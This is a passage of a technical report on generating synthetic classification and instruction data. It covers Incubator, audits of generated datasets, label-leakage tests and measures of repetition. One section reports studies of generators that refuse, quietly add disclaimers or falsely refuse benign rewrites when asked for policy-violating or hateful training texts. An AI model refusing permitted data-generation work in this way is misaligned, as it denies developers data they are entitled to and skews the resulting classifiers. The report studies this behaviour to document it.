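Without a fixed list of labels, the Microsoft template has a problem when the meaning of one class depends on the others. A text about being in love might belong under "optimistic" if the only other class is "pessimistic", but not if "love" is also a class. A class called "other" has no meaning until the remaining classes are known.

*Incubating Text Classifiers Following User Instructions with Nothing but LLM* (Peng and Shang, 2024) addresses this with a generator called Incubator, which writes one text for every class in a single reply. Peng and Shang started with 25 labelled datasets from Hugging Face and rewrote each dataset's description as a request. One description covers 280,000 reviews of Android apps and the history of the apps' code, but they rewrote it as a request only for a model that predicts the star rating of an app review. The matching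 answer is a Python dictionary (a list of named entries) with one real review for each rating from "1 star" to "5 star".

Ten such dictionaries per dataset gave 250 examples. GPT-4 then generated more requests and dictionaries, with two existing examples as a guide each time, until there were 12,000 examples. Peng and Shang fine-tuned Llama 2 on these to write the data for a new request. For each test task, they used the fine-tuned model to produce 1,024 dictionaries and trained a small classifier on them.

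They compared Incubator with ZeroGen, an earlier method that writes texts for each label separately, and gave both methods the same tuning data. On eight standard tasks, classifiers trained on Incubator's data averaged 70.8% and those trained on ZeroGen's averaged 64.7%. Prompting Llama 2 to classify the texts directly gave 61.7%.

The advantage was larger on two of three tasks with an "other" class:

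| Training data | Emotions | Places in the news | Requests to a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 52.7 | 69.3 | 56.5 |
| Incubator without the diversity step | 55.0 | 76.4 | 61.5 |
| Incubator | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.4 |

In the news task, the named classes were America, Iraq, Japan and China, and "other" covered six more countries, including Britain and Russia. ZeroGen's prompt for "other" named the classes to avoid, but ZeroGen still did worse. Listing exclusions therefore seems to be a poor substitute for writing texts for the classes side by side.

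The diversity step also mattered most for "other", which has to cover many different kinds of text. For each request, Peng and Shang generated 1,024 dictionaries and embedded each one by joining the embeddings of its texts. They used the K-means algorithm to sort the dictionaries into eight groups of similar items, then trained the generator on the eight dictionaries nearest to the groups' centres together. Each group supplies one dictionary, whether it contains 500 or 20, so this training makes unusual texts more likely. On the standard tasks the step had a smaller effect, raising the average from 68.7% to 70.8%.

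Writing the classes together can also produce closer contrasts. In one set of text messages, the "positive" example praises an app's new design, and the "other" example is about trouble logging in to an account. But writing them together doesn't prevent accidental cues. The three published examples of "work-related" messages are all statements, and the three "other" messages are all questions to friends. If that pattern ran through the whole dataset, a classifier could learn to rely on question marks.

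Labels with several conditions were harder. When the target was positive messages about food that named a dish, only 40% to 43% of the classifier's top 100 messages were right. Training a separate classifier for each condition and combining their scores raised this to 84% or 85%. For instruction data, this suggests generating and checking each condition separately before combining them into a longer rule.

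Incubator builds a new classifier for every task, but its format also works for a single model that reads instructions. A dictionary with five labels becomes five instances that share one instruction and one label list.

### When the generator avoids one of the classes

A moderation dataset needs texts that break the rules, but safety training makes many generators less likely to write them. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM (2026) also point out that a generator asked only for "unsafe" examples applies its own definition of unsafe, which may not match the policy.

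They use a travel assistant to illustrate how much policies can differ. In a country where adults may drink, the assistant's policy restricts only help for minors. In a country that bans alcohol, the policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks. A tourist's question about good breweries is harmless under the first policy and a violation under the second. A generator asked for "unsafe" questions would be unlikely to produce this one.

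Their pipeline therefore puts the policy in the prompt and adds a few example questions. A guard model, Granite Guardian, then judges each question against the same policy, and the pipeline keeps only the violations. Some open models had trouble writing malicious questions for certain risks. In those cases, an earlier version of the pipeline that didn't use the policy produced safe questions without any warning. The researchers responded by showing the generator more examples, but they give no figures for how often this problem occurred.

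The pipeline also removes questions that sound malicious but are harmless. This suits IBM's purpose of training chatbots to refuse, but a developer training a classifier should keep those questions and label them "allowed", because a classifier is likely to get them wrong. *BARRED*, which also generates data for custom policies, has models debate the labels, as a later section describes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, measured how much generators differ. They sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models, half asking for positive views of an identity group and half for negative ones. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automated judges said so. Results for four of the models were:

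| Generator | Usable replies | Hateful share of usable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% |

These models are old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a high rate of usable replies doesn't guarantee examples of the class the developer needs. GPT-4o-mini answered most of the prompts, but the judges considered very little of what it wrote hateful.

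The Llama figures also show why the request in a prompt is a poor label for the resulting text. Llama answered almost every prompt, so about half of its texts came from requests for negative views. Even if all its hateful texts were in that half, they would make up only about 37% of it. Negative views aren't always hate speech, and a developer who labelled all the texts in that half "hateful" would be wrong most of the time.

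After searching for standard refusal phrases such as "I cannot", Zhang and colleagues identified another 8.6% of outputs as hidden refusals, including texts that ended with a disclaimer and general remarks about hate speech. In label-first data, such a reply would keep the label "hateful", and a classifier could learn to associate disclaimers with violations.

Refusals can also reduce the number of harmless texts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on requests to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset, and were highest for the dataset with the most names of social groups. If a generator also avoids harmless texts that mention these groups, the remaining data may teach a classifier to treat the names themselves as a sign of hate.

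Zhang and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by generating far more texts than they needed. They had 791,283 usable texts, of which 13.9% were hateful. For each of 34 identity groups, they took up to 1,000 hateful texts and an equal number of non-hateful ones. The final training set had 67,452 texts, less than a tenth of what they had generated.

### Auditing 720 generated rows

Most published datasets give only the totals after cleaning. Argilla's *Generate synthetic text classification data*, a tutorial for its open-source library distilabel, also prints the raw label counts, so readers can check what the generator returned.

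The process starts with 20 real news stories from a dataset with four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Twelve stories are about world news, six about sports, two about business and none about science or technology. The aim is to fill these gaps and to create a second task, separating fact-based from opinion-based articles.

The code combines eight phrasings, such as "Classify news article as" and "Label the news article using", with pairs of labels. Each phrasing appears with four randomly chosen pairs of topics and once with the fact and opinion labels, which makes 40 task prompts. Three levels of difficulty and three of clarity give nine settings, and Llama 3.1 8B writes two examples for each prompt in each setting:

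40 × 9 × 2 = 720 rows

The prompt is the Microsoft template without the slot for text length. In the library, Argilla's *GenerateTextClassificationData* handles this step and chooses the difficulty and clarity at random if the developer doesn't set them.

Of the 720 rows, 25 (3.5%) have no label or one that isn't on either list. Argilla keeps only exact matches, which removes all 25. A more careful clean-up would treat them differently:

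| Label returned | Rows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One of the six allowed labels | 695 | Keep the row for now. |
| None | 20 | Read the saved raw reply. Repair the JSON if possible, or generate the row again. |
| "Opinion Based" | 1 | Change it to "Opinion-based", which differs only in punctuation and capitals. |
| "Opinion" | 1 | Change it to "Opinion-based" if the prompt offered that label. |
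| "Science" | 1 | Change it to "Sci/Tech" if the prompt offered that label. |
| "Environment" or "News/Opinion" | 2 | Discard the row, because no allowed label clearly matches. |

Software can do the first part of this by ignoring capitals, spaces and hyphens when it compares labels. Changes like "Science" to "Sci/Tech" need a short list of approved substitutions. Letting the software pick the most similar label is risky, since it would find a match for "Environment" too. *Self-Instruct* adds another useful check by discarding cases where the same text has different labels under one instruction. This rule shouldn't apply across instructions, where different labels for the same text can be correct.

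A bigger problem is that the 695 valid rows are unevenly split between topics, with 275 for Sci/Tech and only 64 for Sports. The random choice of topic pairs may be partly responsible. On average, each topic would appear in 16 of the 32 topic prompts, or 288 rows, but the actual number varies from run to run. Llama may also choose some topics more often than others when given a pair. Argilla doesn't list the pairs that came up, so the counts don't show how much each cause contributed. Using each of the six possible pairs equally often would rule out the first cause.

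There are two simple ways to even out the topics:

| Topic | Rows | Reduce all to 64 | Bring all to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci/Tech | 275 | discard 211 | discard 145 |
| Business | 130 | discard 66 | no change |
| World | 86 | discard 22 | generate 44 |
| Sports | 64 | no change | generate 66 |
| Total afterwards | | 256 | 520 |

Reducing every topic to 64 rows requires no new rows but discards more than half of the existing ones. The developer would need 110 new rows to bring every topic to 130, and the prompts for these should state the label so that the new rows don't repeat the imbalance. Argilla avoids the problem by training on only eight rows per label, which is enough for the few-example method it uses but would waste most of the data in instruction tuning.

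The labels can be wrong even when the counts are equal. Each topic prompt offered only two labels, but the final classifier has to choose among four. For a generated text about the European Central Bank raising interest rates, the prompt offered "Business or World", and Llama chose "Business". If the choice had been "World or Sports", the label would have been "World", which is wrong once "Business" is available. This is harmless in instruction data as long as each row keeps its own two-label instruction. When rows from different pairs go into one four-label task, as they do here, someone has to relabel them with all four options. The filter also accepts any of the four topics, so it would keep a row where Llama answered "Business" to a prompt that offered only "World" and "Sports".

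Argilla reports 83.3% accuracy for the topic classifier and 90.9% for fact versus opinion. Nearly all of the test rows were generated too, so these figures mostly measure agreement with Llama's labels. The test sets were also smaller than intended. Argilla trained on 16 of the 140 fact and opinion rows and meant to test on the other 124, but no whole number of correct answers out of 124 gives the reported 90.909%. The test sets probably shrank because row numbers restart from zero in each of the nine settings, and the code removes every row with the same number as a training row, including many that weren't used in training.

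At the end, Argilla tries the fact and opinion classifier on "The new iPhone is expected to be released next month," which the classifier labels "Opinion-based". The instruction never defined either label or mentioned predictions, so this label could be right or wrong.

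## Finding and removing label leakage

Generated data can have correct labels and still train a poor classifier if the labels leak into the texts through some cue. Test data made in the same way contains the same cue, so the classifier's test scores may even rise, and the weakness then appears only on real texts.

### Where the cues come from

The invented examples below show five kinds of leak. Most are for the housing association that sorts its tenants' messages.

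| Leak | Example | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Label name in the text | Messages labelled "emergency" often begin "This is an emergency!" | Look for the word. |
| Hint in the instruction | "Decide whether this abusive message breaks the rule against harassment." | Answer "violation" whenever the instruction calls a message abusive. |
| Position or majority class | The correct label always comes first in the list, or 90% of the messages are repairs. | Pick the first or the most common label. |
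| Style, length or format | Emergencies are one line in capitals. Repairs are three polite paragraphs. | Judge by length and capitals. |
| Source of the text | A model wrote every emergency, and real tenants wrote every repair. | Recognise a model's writing. |

The position leak is easy to create by accident. Microsoft's template for classification examples puts the correct label before the misleading one. If the code that builds the instructions keeps that order, the first label is correct in every row.

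A hint can be as short as one sentence. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) deliberately added "I think this solution is correct", the opposite opinion or a statement of uncertainty to maths problems with proposed solutions. A developer can test for this kind of shortcut by adding each sentence in turn to the same instance and checking whether the model's answer changes.

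The source leak is common in safety data, where developers often combine datasets from different places. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal features, and it identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset consists mostly of attacks and another mostly of harmless requests, a classifier can do almost as well by recognising the dataset as by recognising attacks. The paper also tested removing the signals that identified the dataset from the model's internal activations. On datasets left out of training, performance fell by 1.75 points overall, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. It is probably safer to fix the data by giving every class the same mix of real and generated texts.

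### How much a leak can add

Suppose a task has four equally common labels. In the generated data, 40% of the texts contain the name of a label, and the name is correct 95% of the time. A rule that reads the name where there is one, and otherwise guesses, would score:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.38 + 0.15 = 53%

Guessing alone would score 25%. In general, if a share *c* of the texts contains a cue that is right with probability *a*, and there are *k* equally common labels, the rule scores *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) / *k*.

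The leak also inflates the score of a model that has learned something useful. If a model correctly classifies 70% of the texts without a label name, its score on the generated data is 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 80%. If only 10% of real messages contain a label name, the same model scores 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 72.5% on real messages. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that label names are just as reliable in real messages, where a tenant might write, "It's not an emergency, but the kitchen tap is dripping."

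Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, applied almost exactly this rule to court decisions from five European countries. His labels, such as the type of court or the form of the decision, came from the courts' own records. The rule searched the first 1,500 characters for label names and chose the longest one it found, or the most common label if it found none. It identified the type of French court in 84% of cases, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common label. It also distinguished Dutch rulings from advisory opinions in 96% of cases, compared with 50%. The scores are high because a decision by France's Cour de cassation, for example, opens with the words "Cour de cassation".

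### Tests that find a leak

Most tests for leakage remove the information that the task is meant to require and check whether the label is still predictable.

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Label-name count | Count how often label names appear in generated and real texts, and how often the name is the correct label. | The names are much more common or more reliable in the generated texts. |
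| Instruction only | Train a classifier on the instructions and labels, with the texts left out. | It scores well above chance. |
| Options only | Train a classifier on the lists of possible answers alone. | It picks the correct answer more often than chance. |
| Bag of words | Train a simple classifier on the words in each text, ignoring their order. | A few words with no real connection to the task do most of the work. |
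| Masking | Replace the label names with a neutral marker, retrain and compare the scores. | The score falls sharply. |
| Shuffled options | Ask about the same text several times with the labels in different orders. | The answer changes with the order. |

The instruction-only test also detects uneven classes. If 90% of the texts for one instruction are labelled as repairs, a classifier can score 90% on that task without reading any of them. The bag-of-words test takes more judgement to interpret. Words such as "goalkeeper" are good evidence that a story is about sport, so a high score alone isn't suspicious on a topic task.

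Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, show how strong the cues in generated text can be. They studied natural language inference, where the label depends on a pair of sentences. Crowd workers built SNLI, a dataset for this task, by writing three sentences for each photo caption they read, one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions.

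They then trained classifiers on the written sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether "Two women are swimming in a pool" is true of a photo without knowing what the photo shows, so the classifiers should have been right about a third of the time. They scored 72% on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% on the generated ones.

To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated how often each word came with each label:

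p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

They kept words with a value of at least 0.8 and sorted them by frequency. In GPT-4's data, "swimming" appeared 16,281 times, 92% of them in false sentences. Swimming is a safe choice for a false sentence because people can't swim while doing most other things. Some cues came from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch" were cues for Llama's "might be true" sentences, and both words were in the prompt's example of such a sentence.

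With only the ten most informative words, a simple classifier scored over 60% on each generated dataset. On the human-written data, a ten-word classifier did barely better than always choosing the most common label. Proebsting and Poliak still agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% for SNLI, so checking only whether the labels are correct would miss this leak.

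The answer options can also leak the label if each text has its own list. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct answers in multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. On MMLU, a test drawn largely from human exams, it scored 39%, against 25% by chance. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to bring each list up to ten. This lowered chance to 10%, but the model scored 41%. On a version of MMLU that was entirely generated, it scored 61%.

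One reason may be that wrong answers written by models have a recognisable style. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from different models resembled each other and were generally unlike those written by people. The misleading labels in Microsoft's data could have a similar problem, but a task with one fixed list of labels can't have it, because every text has the same options.

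In these tests, a trained classifier can detect leakage that a prompted one misses. Chandak and colleagues' model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when they only prompted it, compared with 41% after training. *BenchMarker* (2026) prompts three strong models with the options alone and flags leaking questions by majority vote, which reduces the noise from any one model. But training data should be tested with a trained classifier, since the final model will be trained on that data and can learn the same cues.

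For cues such as length and punctuation, a developer needs to know what score could arise by chance. *Narrow Decision Models*, the project on Portuguese legal communications, uses a permutation test, which works like this:

1. Train a small classifier on surface features only, such as length, metadata and whether certain phrases appear.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts and train again. Repeat this many times to get a range of chance scores.
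3. Compare the score on the real labels with that range. A score above it means that surface features predict the label.
4. Plant a known cue, such as an exclamation mark in some of the emergencies, and check that the test finds it.

Without the last step, a developer can't tell a clean dataset from a test that is too weak to find anything.

Shuffling the labels doesn't show what kind of information a classifier uses. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), shuffling the labels of generated course reviews lowered a classifier's F1 score from 0.276 to 0.182, the same as a trivial baseline. This showed that the reviews contained information about their labels, but a leak would have caused the same drop. The permutation test for leakage therefore has to use only surface features.

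Some surface features are legitimate evidence for a label. In *Narrow Decision Models*, an institution that isn't a party to a case can be a good reason to sort a communication a certain way. The project allows such a feature for that one label, then checks only the examples that share it. It must be possible to separate the labels of these examples using the text, but not using metadata alone. For the housing association, a smell of gas is a good reason to choose "emergency", but the data should also include messages about gas that aren't emergencies, such as a question about a gas bill.

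All these tests require the developer to know which cues to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest other cues. The model reads batches of texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text. Ordinary software can then count how often each pattern occurs with each label, so the result doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

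### An audit of generated patents

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, a study from May 2026, used several of these methods on one dataset. The researchers had 165 real patents for assistive technology, each with one or more of 64 labels, such as "Cochlear Implants". Six open models each wrote about 21,600 to 28,200 new texts. The prompts listed the target labels, so the researchers worried that the models would repeat them in the texts.

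Label names appeared more often in the generated texts than in real patents. At least one label name appeared in 50% of the real patents and in 79% to 91% of the generated texts, depending on the generator. Real patents averaged 0.67 different label names per document, while texts from Qwen3-4B, the generator that used them most, averaged 1.72.

The researchers ran four controls on their main classifier, BERT-for-Patents, one of which was masking the label names. Much of the classifier's rise in F1 from 0.120 to 0.702 came from having more training data.

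| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Mask the label names in all texts and retrain | The score fell from 0.702 to 0.654. About 94% of the gain survived. |
| Remove the label names from the prompts, generate new texts and retrain | The score fell from 0.693 to 0.593. About 83% of the gain survived. |
| Score only the 58 narrow labels, without six broad ones such as "Hearing" | Between 96% and 97% of the gain survived. |
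| Check whether labels named unusually often in the generated texts gained more | There was no significant correlation for any generator. |

Masking is the most direct of the four. It also lowered the score without generated data, from 0.120 to 0.109, so the gain from that data shrank only from 0.582 to 0.545. But masking removed only the exact names and their common plurals, so a classifier could still use a synonym.

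Removing the names from the prompts had a larger effect, but that effect is harder to interpret. The generator had less information about what to write, so some texts may have fitted their labels less well. The prompts still contained three real patents as examples, which could reveal the category in other words. The reported surviving share of 86% is a ratio of scores, 0.593 divided by 0.693. Measured from the starting score of 0.120, about 83% of the gain survived.

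The result for the narrow labels shows that the broad labels were not the only ones to improve, but it is weak evidence about leakage because a narrow label's name can leak just as easily. The lack of a correlation in the last control is more relevant. If the names had caused most of the gain, the labels whose names the generators overused should have gained more than the others.

When the researchers removed the label names from the prompts, the score of a second classifier, ModernBERT, fell from 0.622 to 0.029, mostly because of a numerical fault on the computers used for that run. They first concluded that ModernBERT's gain had depended almost entirely on the names. But masking the names in the evaluation texts made no difference, and neither did shortening the texts. The score recovered to 0.417 only when they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers and used a more standard method for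 calculating attention. An appendix still describes the drop as a real difference between the two classifiers, but the main text corrects this.

The researchers suggest that the remaining gap, from 0.622 to 0.417, comes from differences in the training texts, though leakage could still explain some of it. They also found that ModernBERT's score on the real patents alone fell from 0.314 to 0.091 on the new system with the original settings. Rerunning that unchanged baseline alongside the control would have exposed the fault much earlier, and this precaution takes little extra work in any test that involves retraining.

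A developer should aim to match the rate of label names in real text rather than removing them all. Half of the real patents contain a label name, often because it is the ordinary term for the device. Generated patents that never mentioned cochlear implants would be less realistic, and a classifier trained on them would miss useful evidence. The generated data should also match how often the names indicate the correct label. If real tenants often write "emergency" about problems that can wait, the generated data should include such messages. A few hundred unlabelled messages are enough to estimate how common the words are, but someone has to label a sample to find out how often they are right.

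### Leaks in existing datasets

Borrowed data needs the same checks. *BARRED* set out to test whether a guard model could tell if an AI assistant's research plan followed its instructions. It started with 112 plans meant to be faulty. All 112 had the same fault, a missing tag at the end. The missing tag was a real violation, so the labels were correct, but a single line of code could have found every faulty plan.

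They repaired the set by restoring the tag in all 112 plans. They used 30 of the corrected plans as seeds for generating training data and kept the other 82 as examples of good plans. A person then introduced different faults into copies of these 82 to make 82 faulty plans. The good and faulty plans therefore have the same general style and length, so the model has to find the fault to tell them apart.

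Legal datasets often leak labels because courts write their documents after deciding the case, so the text can include information that a lawyer with a new case wouldn't have. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) worked with two popular datasets for predicting which laws apply to a case from its facts, and found case descriptions that included the correct labels. The description of one Indian case mentioned Sections 302, 34 and 452 of the penal code, which were exactly its three labels.

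Telling a language model to leave out the answer doesn't reliably prevent label leakage. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of UK Employment Tribunal claims from summaries that a language model wrote using a prompt designed to exclude the outcome. At least one of two experts still found a clue to the result in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims. A phrase such as "claimant failed to" suggests a loss without stating it.

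Watson and colleagues then had another language model pick out suspicious phrases from the 5,000 that their classifier used. It chose 200, or 4%. They ran the classifier in four ways and scored it by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspicious phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 60.9 |
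| Trained and tested without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |

The 200 phrases alone were nearly enough to predict the labels, but removing them barely changed performance because other words carry much of the same information. A high score on a partial-input test therefore shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much a model's performance would drop without it.

The list of phrases was also rough. Two legal reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of a small sample, while the language model agreed with one of them on only 67% and with the other on 53%. The model listed "unauthorised deduction from", which may just name the type of claim. It probably also missed some real clues, so the score of 61.6 may still partly reflect leakage.

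Ovcharov's results show that models also differ in how much they use a leak. He masked the label names in six tasks and tested nine language models on the same documents. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Qwen3 32B dropped from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch documents, which is close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original score on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the sixth.

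The best and worst models were only 0.6 points apart on the Dutch task when the names were visible, but 47.6 points apart when the names were masked. A developer who compared models on the leaking version would have seen no reason to prefer one over another.

You also can't tell from a model's score whether it uses the names. In the French court task, the name-reading rule scored 84%, but masking the names lowered the typical model's score by only 1.1 points. On a Polish task, the models used more than the names, even though they scored barely higher than the rule. After masking, the rule fell from 66.5% to 33.2%, while the models still scored between 57% and 71%.

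Some of the losses came from the format of the answers rather than from leakage. Without the label names, Claude Haiku 4.5 more often answered with a paragraph instead of one word, and the scoring software read only the first line. Like the numerical fault in the patent study, this made a technical problem look like dependence on the names.

### What each repair costs

It makes more sense to give the generator a rough target, such as using the label's name in one message out of ten, and then count the results, than to ban label names as Microsoft's template does. A ban takes almost no effort to add, but the tribunal summaries show how much can get past one, and a ban that worked perfectly would make label names rarer than they are in real text.

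Masking existing texts also takes little work, but it needs a good list of words. Ovcharov had to include the different grammatical forms of each Polish and Czech label. His masks still left other clues, such as the name of the office that issues every Dutch advisory opinion. Courts cite laws in many ways, so Pawar and colleagues hid every number, which removed the section numbers but also dates and sums of money. They judged that dates and sums rarely matter when predicting which law applies. For the housing association, the same mask would hide how many days a tenant has been without heating, which could determine whether the message is an emergency.

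A masked dataset also differs from the real messages the classifier will receive. Those messages contain label names and no masks, so the developer would have to mask them too. For instruction data, masking is therefore more useful as a test than as a permanent change.

Rewriting keeps the row and can make it more useful. A developer could take a message about a burst pipe and change only whether the water is still running, which gives two nearly identical texts with different labels. The best evidence in this report for such pairs comes from images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) edited unsafe pictures into very similar safe ones. With few training examples, guard models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on unpaired pictures. The main drawback is that someone has to check the label of every rewritten text. The developer should also rewrite texts from all classes, or the style of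 the rewriting could become a new cue.

Deletion is simple but can waste a lot of data. In the earlier example, 40 out of every 100 generated texts contain a label name. If the rate in real text is 10%, the developer should keep all 60 texts without a name and about 7 of those with one, which means deleting a third of the dataset. Deletion can also balance the lengths of texts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of tools that detect AI-written text, matched the lengths of human and machine texts so that the tools couldn't rely on length. That removes only one cue, and the tools are designed to find others.

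Deleting the rows that one test flags may not remove the leak. Researchers made GoldenSwag by filtering HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, because models could often answer its questions from the options alone. Prompted models were less accurate on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when given only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. After deleting rows, a developer should therefore check the remaining ones by training a new classifier on them, preferably of a different type from the one used to select the deletions.

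## Measuring and reducing repetition

Repetition is a fault of the dataset as a whole, so the tests for leakage won't find it. A thousand instructions can all be valid, with correct labels and no revealing cues, even though most of them are for classifying the sentiment of product reviews. The model is then trained repeatedly on the same few decisions, and the developer pays for every redundant example.

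### Why a generator repeats itself

Separate calls to a model can repeat the same ideas because each call has no record of earlier ones and doesn't draw at random from a wide range. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other model families also gave some numbers disproportionately often.

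Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, is a limited fix for this. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their targets, the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, far above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

The same model matched the target much more closely when it gave many answers at once. Jang and colleagues measured the error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Eight ways of requesting one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of examples in one call, or for the probabilities themselves, reduced the error to 0.03. This helps explain why brainstorming 20 tasks in one reply gives more variety than making 20 separate requests.

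Training a model to follow instructions makes the problem worse. The untuned version of Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.20 on these tests and the tuned version 0.54. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human ratings that developers use in this training, because people tend to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters still tended to score the more predictable response as more helpful. If several answers are equally good, this preference changes their probabilities as follows:

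p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ > 1

Suppose an untuned model proposes a sentiment task 60% of the time and a sarcasm task 40% of the time. If γ were 5, tuning would change those shares to 88% and 12%.

Ratings can't be the only cause, though. Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, a model whose intermediate versions are public. Its error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, before any training on preferences, and to 0.41 after the preference stage. Using an untuned model would solve only part of the problem, because all three that they compared failed on the targets with five unequal options.

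### Different words or a different task

Some differences between instructions matter more than others. The table starts from "Classify the tweet as positive or negative" and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | New instruction | What the model must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Say whether this tweet is positive or negative. | Nothing |
| Task | Classify the tweet as sarcastic or sincere. | Make another decision about the same text |
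| Domain | Classify the tenant's message as positive or negative. | Make the same decision about another kind of text |
| Label space | Classify the tweet as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. | Draw more boundaries |

A count of unique instructions adds these together. It can grow quickly through rewording or recombination alone, as with DynaGuard's 40,000 policies built from 5,000 rules. A developer should therefore count tasks, domains and label lists separately. Label lists are the easiest to count, because software can sort each one alphabetically and then count the distinct lists.

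### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether two instructions are identical | Any rewording |
| ROUGE-L | The words two instructions share in the same order | Synonyms, and differences between tasks that share a sentence pattern |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two embeddings are | Small changes to a rule that alter the correct label |
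| Cluster count | The number of groups of similar embeddings | How evenly the groups are filled, and anything the embeddings miss |
| Verb-noun count | The main verb and its object, such as "write" and "story" | Instructions without that structure, and the labels |

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues accepted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. The score depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in both instructions in the same order, with or without gaps. If that sequence has *L* words and the instructions have *m* and *n* words, the score is:

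ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Here are three new instructions compared with "Classify the tweet as positive or negative", which has seven words:

| New instruction | Shared words in order | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the tweet as sarcastic or sincere | classify, the, tweet, as, or | 10/14 = 0.71 | Rejected, although the task is different |
| Label the post as positive or negative | the, as, positive, or, negative | 10/14 = 0.71 | Rejected, correctly |
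| Decide whether this tweet expresses approval or disapproval | tweet, or | 4/15 = 0.27 | Accepted, although the task is nearly the same |

The sarcasm task and the reworded sentiment task have exactly the same score, so no cut-off could keep one and reject the other.

Sentences repeated in every instruction cause another problem. If every instruction ends with the same 20 words about the answer format, a seven-word task and an eight-word task with no other words in common score 40/55, or 0.73, and the filter would reject one of them. Developers should remove these shared sentences before they compare instructions.

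A strict cut-off also wastes money. In *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) calculated that the *Self-Instruct* method had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. They raised the cut-off to 0.85, which discarded only about 20%. To make up for the extra similarity, they sorted the instructions into groups and took one from each group for every training batch. They also replaced weak seeds as training went on. The full method cut data costs by 36% and raised accuracy by 5.2%, but these figures don't show how much the looser cut-off contributed.

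Embeddings can catch duplicates that share no words, such as "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", an example from *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. Choosing a similarity cut-off is difficult because answers to the same prompt can score high even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only about 0.1.

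A filter set at 0.8 could therefore discard many good ideas from a dataset written with one prompt. The risk grows with the dataset, because the filter compares each new item with every stored one and rejects it if any score is too high. A low cut-off would probably also treat the gaming forum's two cheating rules as duplicates, although they give opposite labels to the same post. It makes sense to choose the cut-off by labeling a few hundred pairs from the dataset itself as "same task" or "different task".

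Cluster counts depend heavily on the clustering method. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics and grouped the answers with three standard algorithms. Depending on the topic, one algorithm found 22 to 41 groups, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. A count is useful only for comparing datasets of the same size that were clustered with the same method, preferably at several settings.

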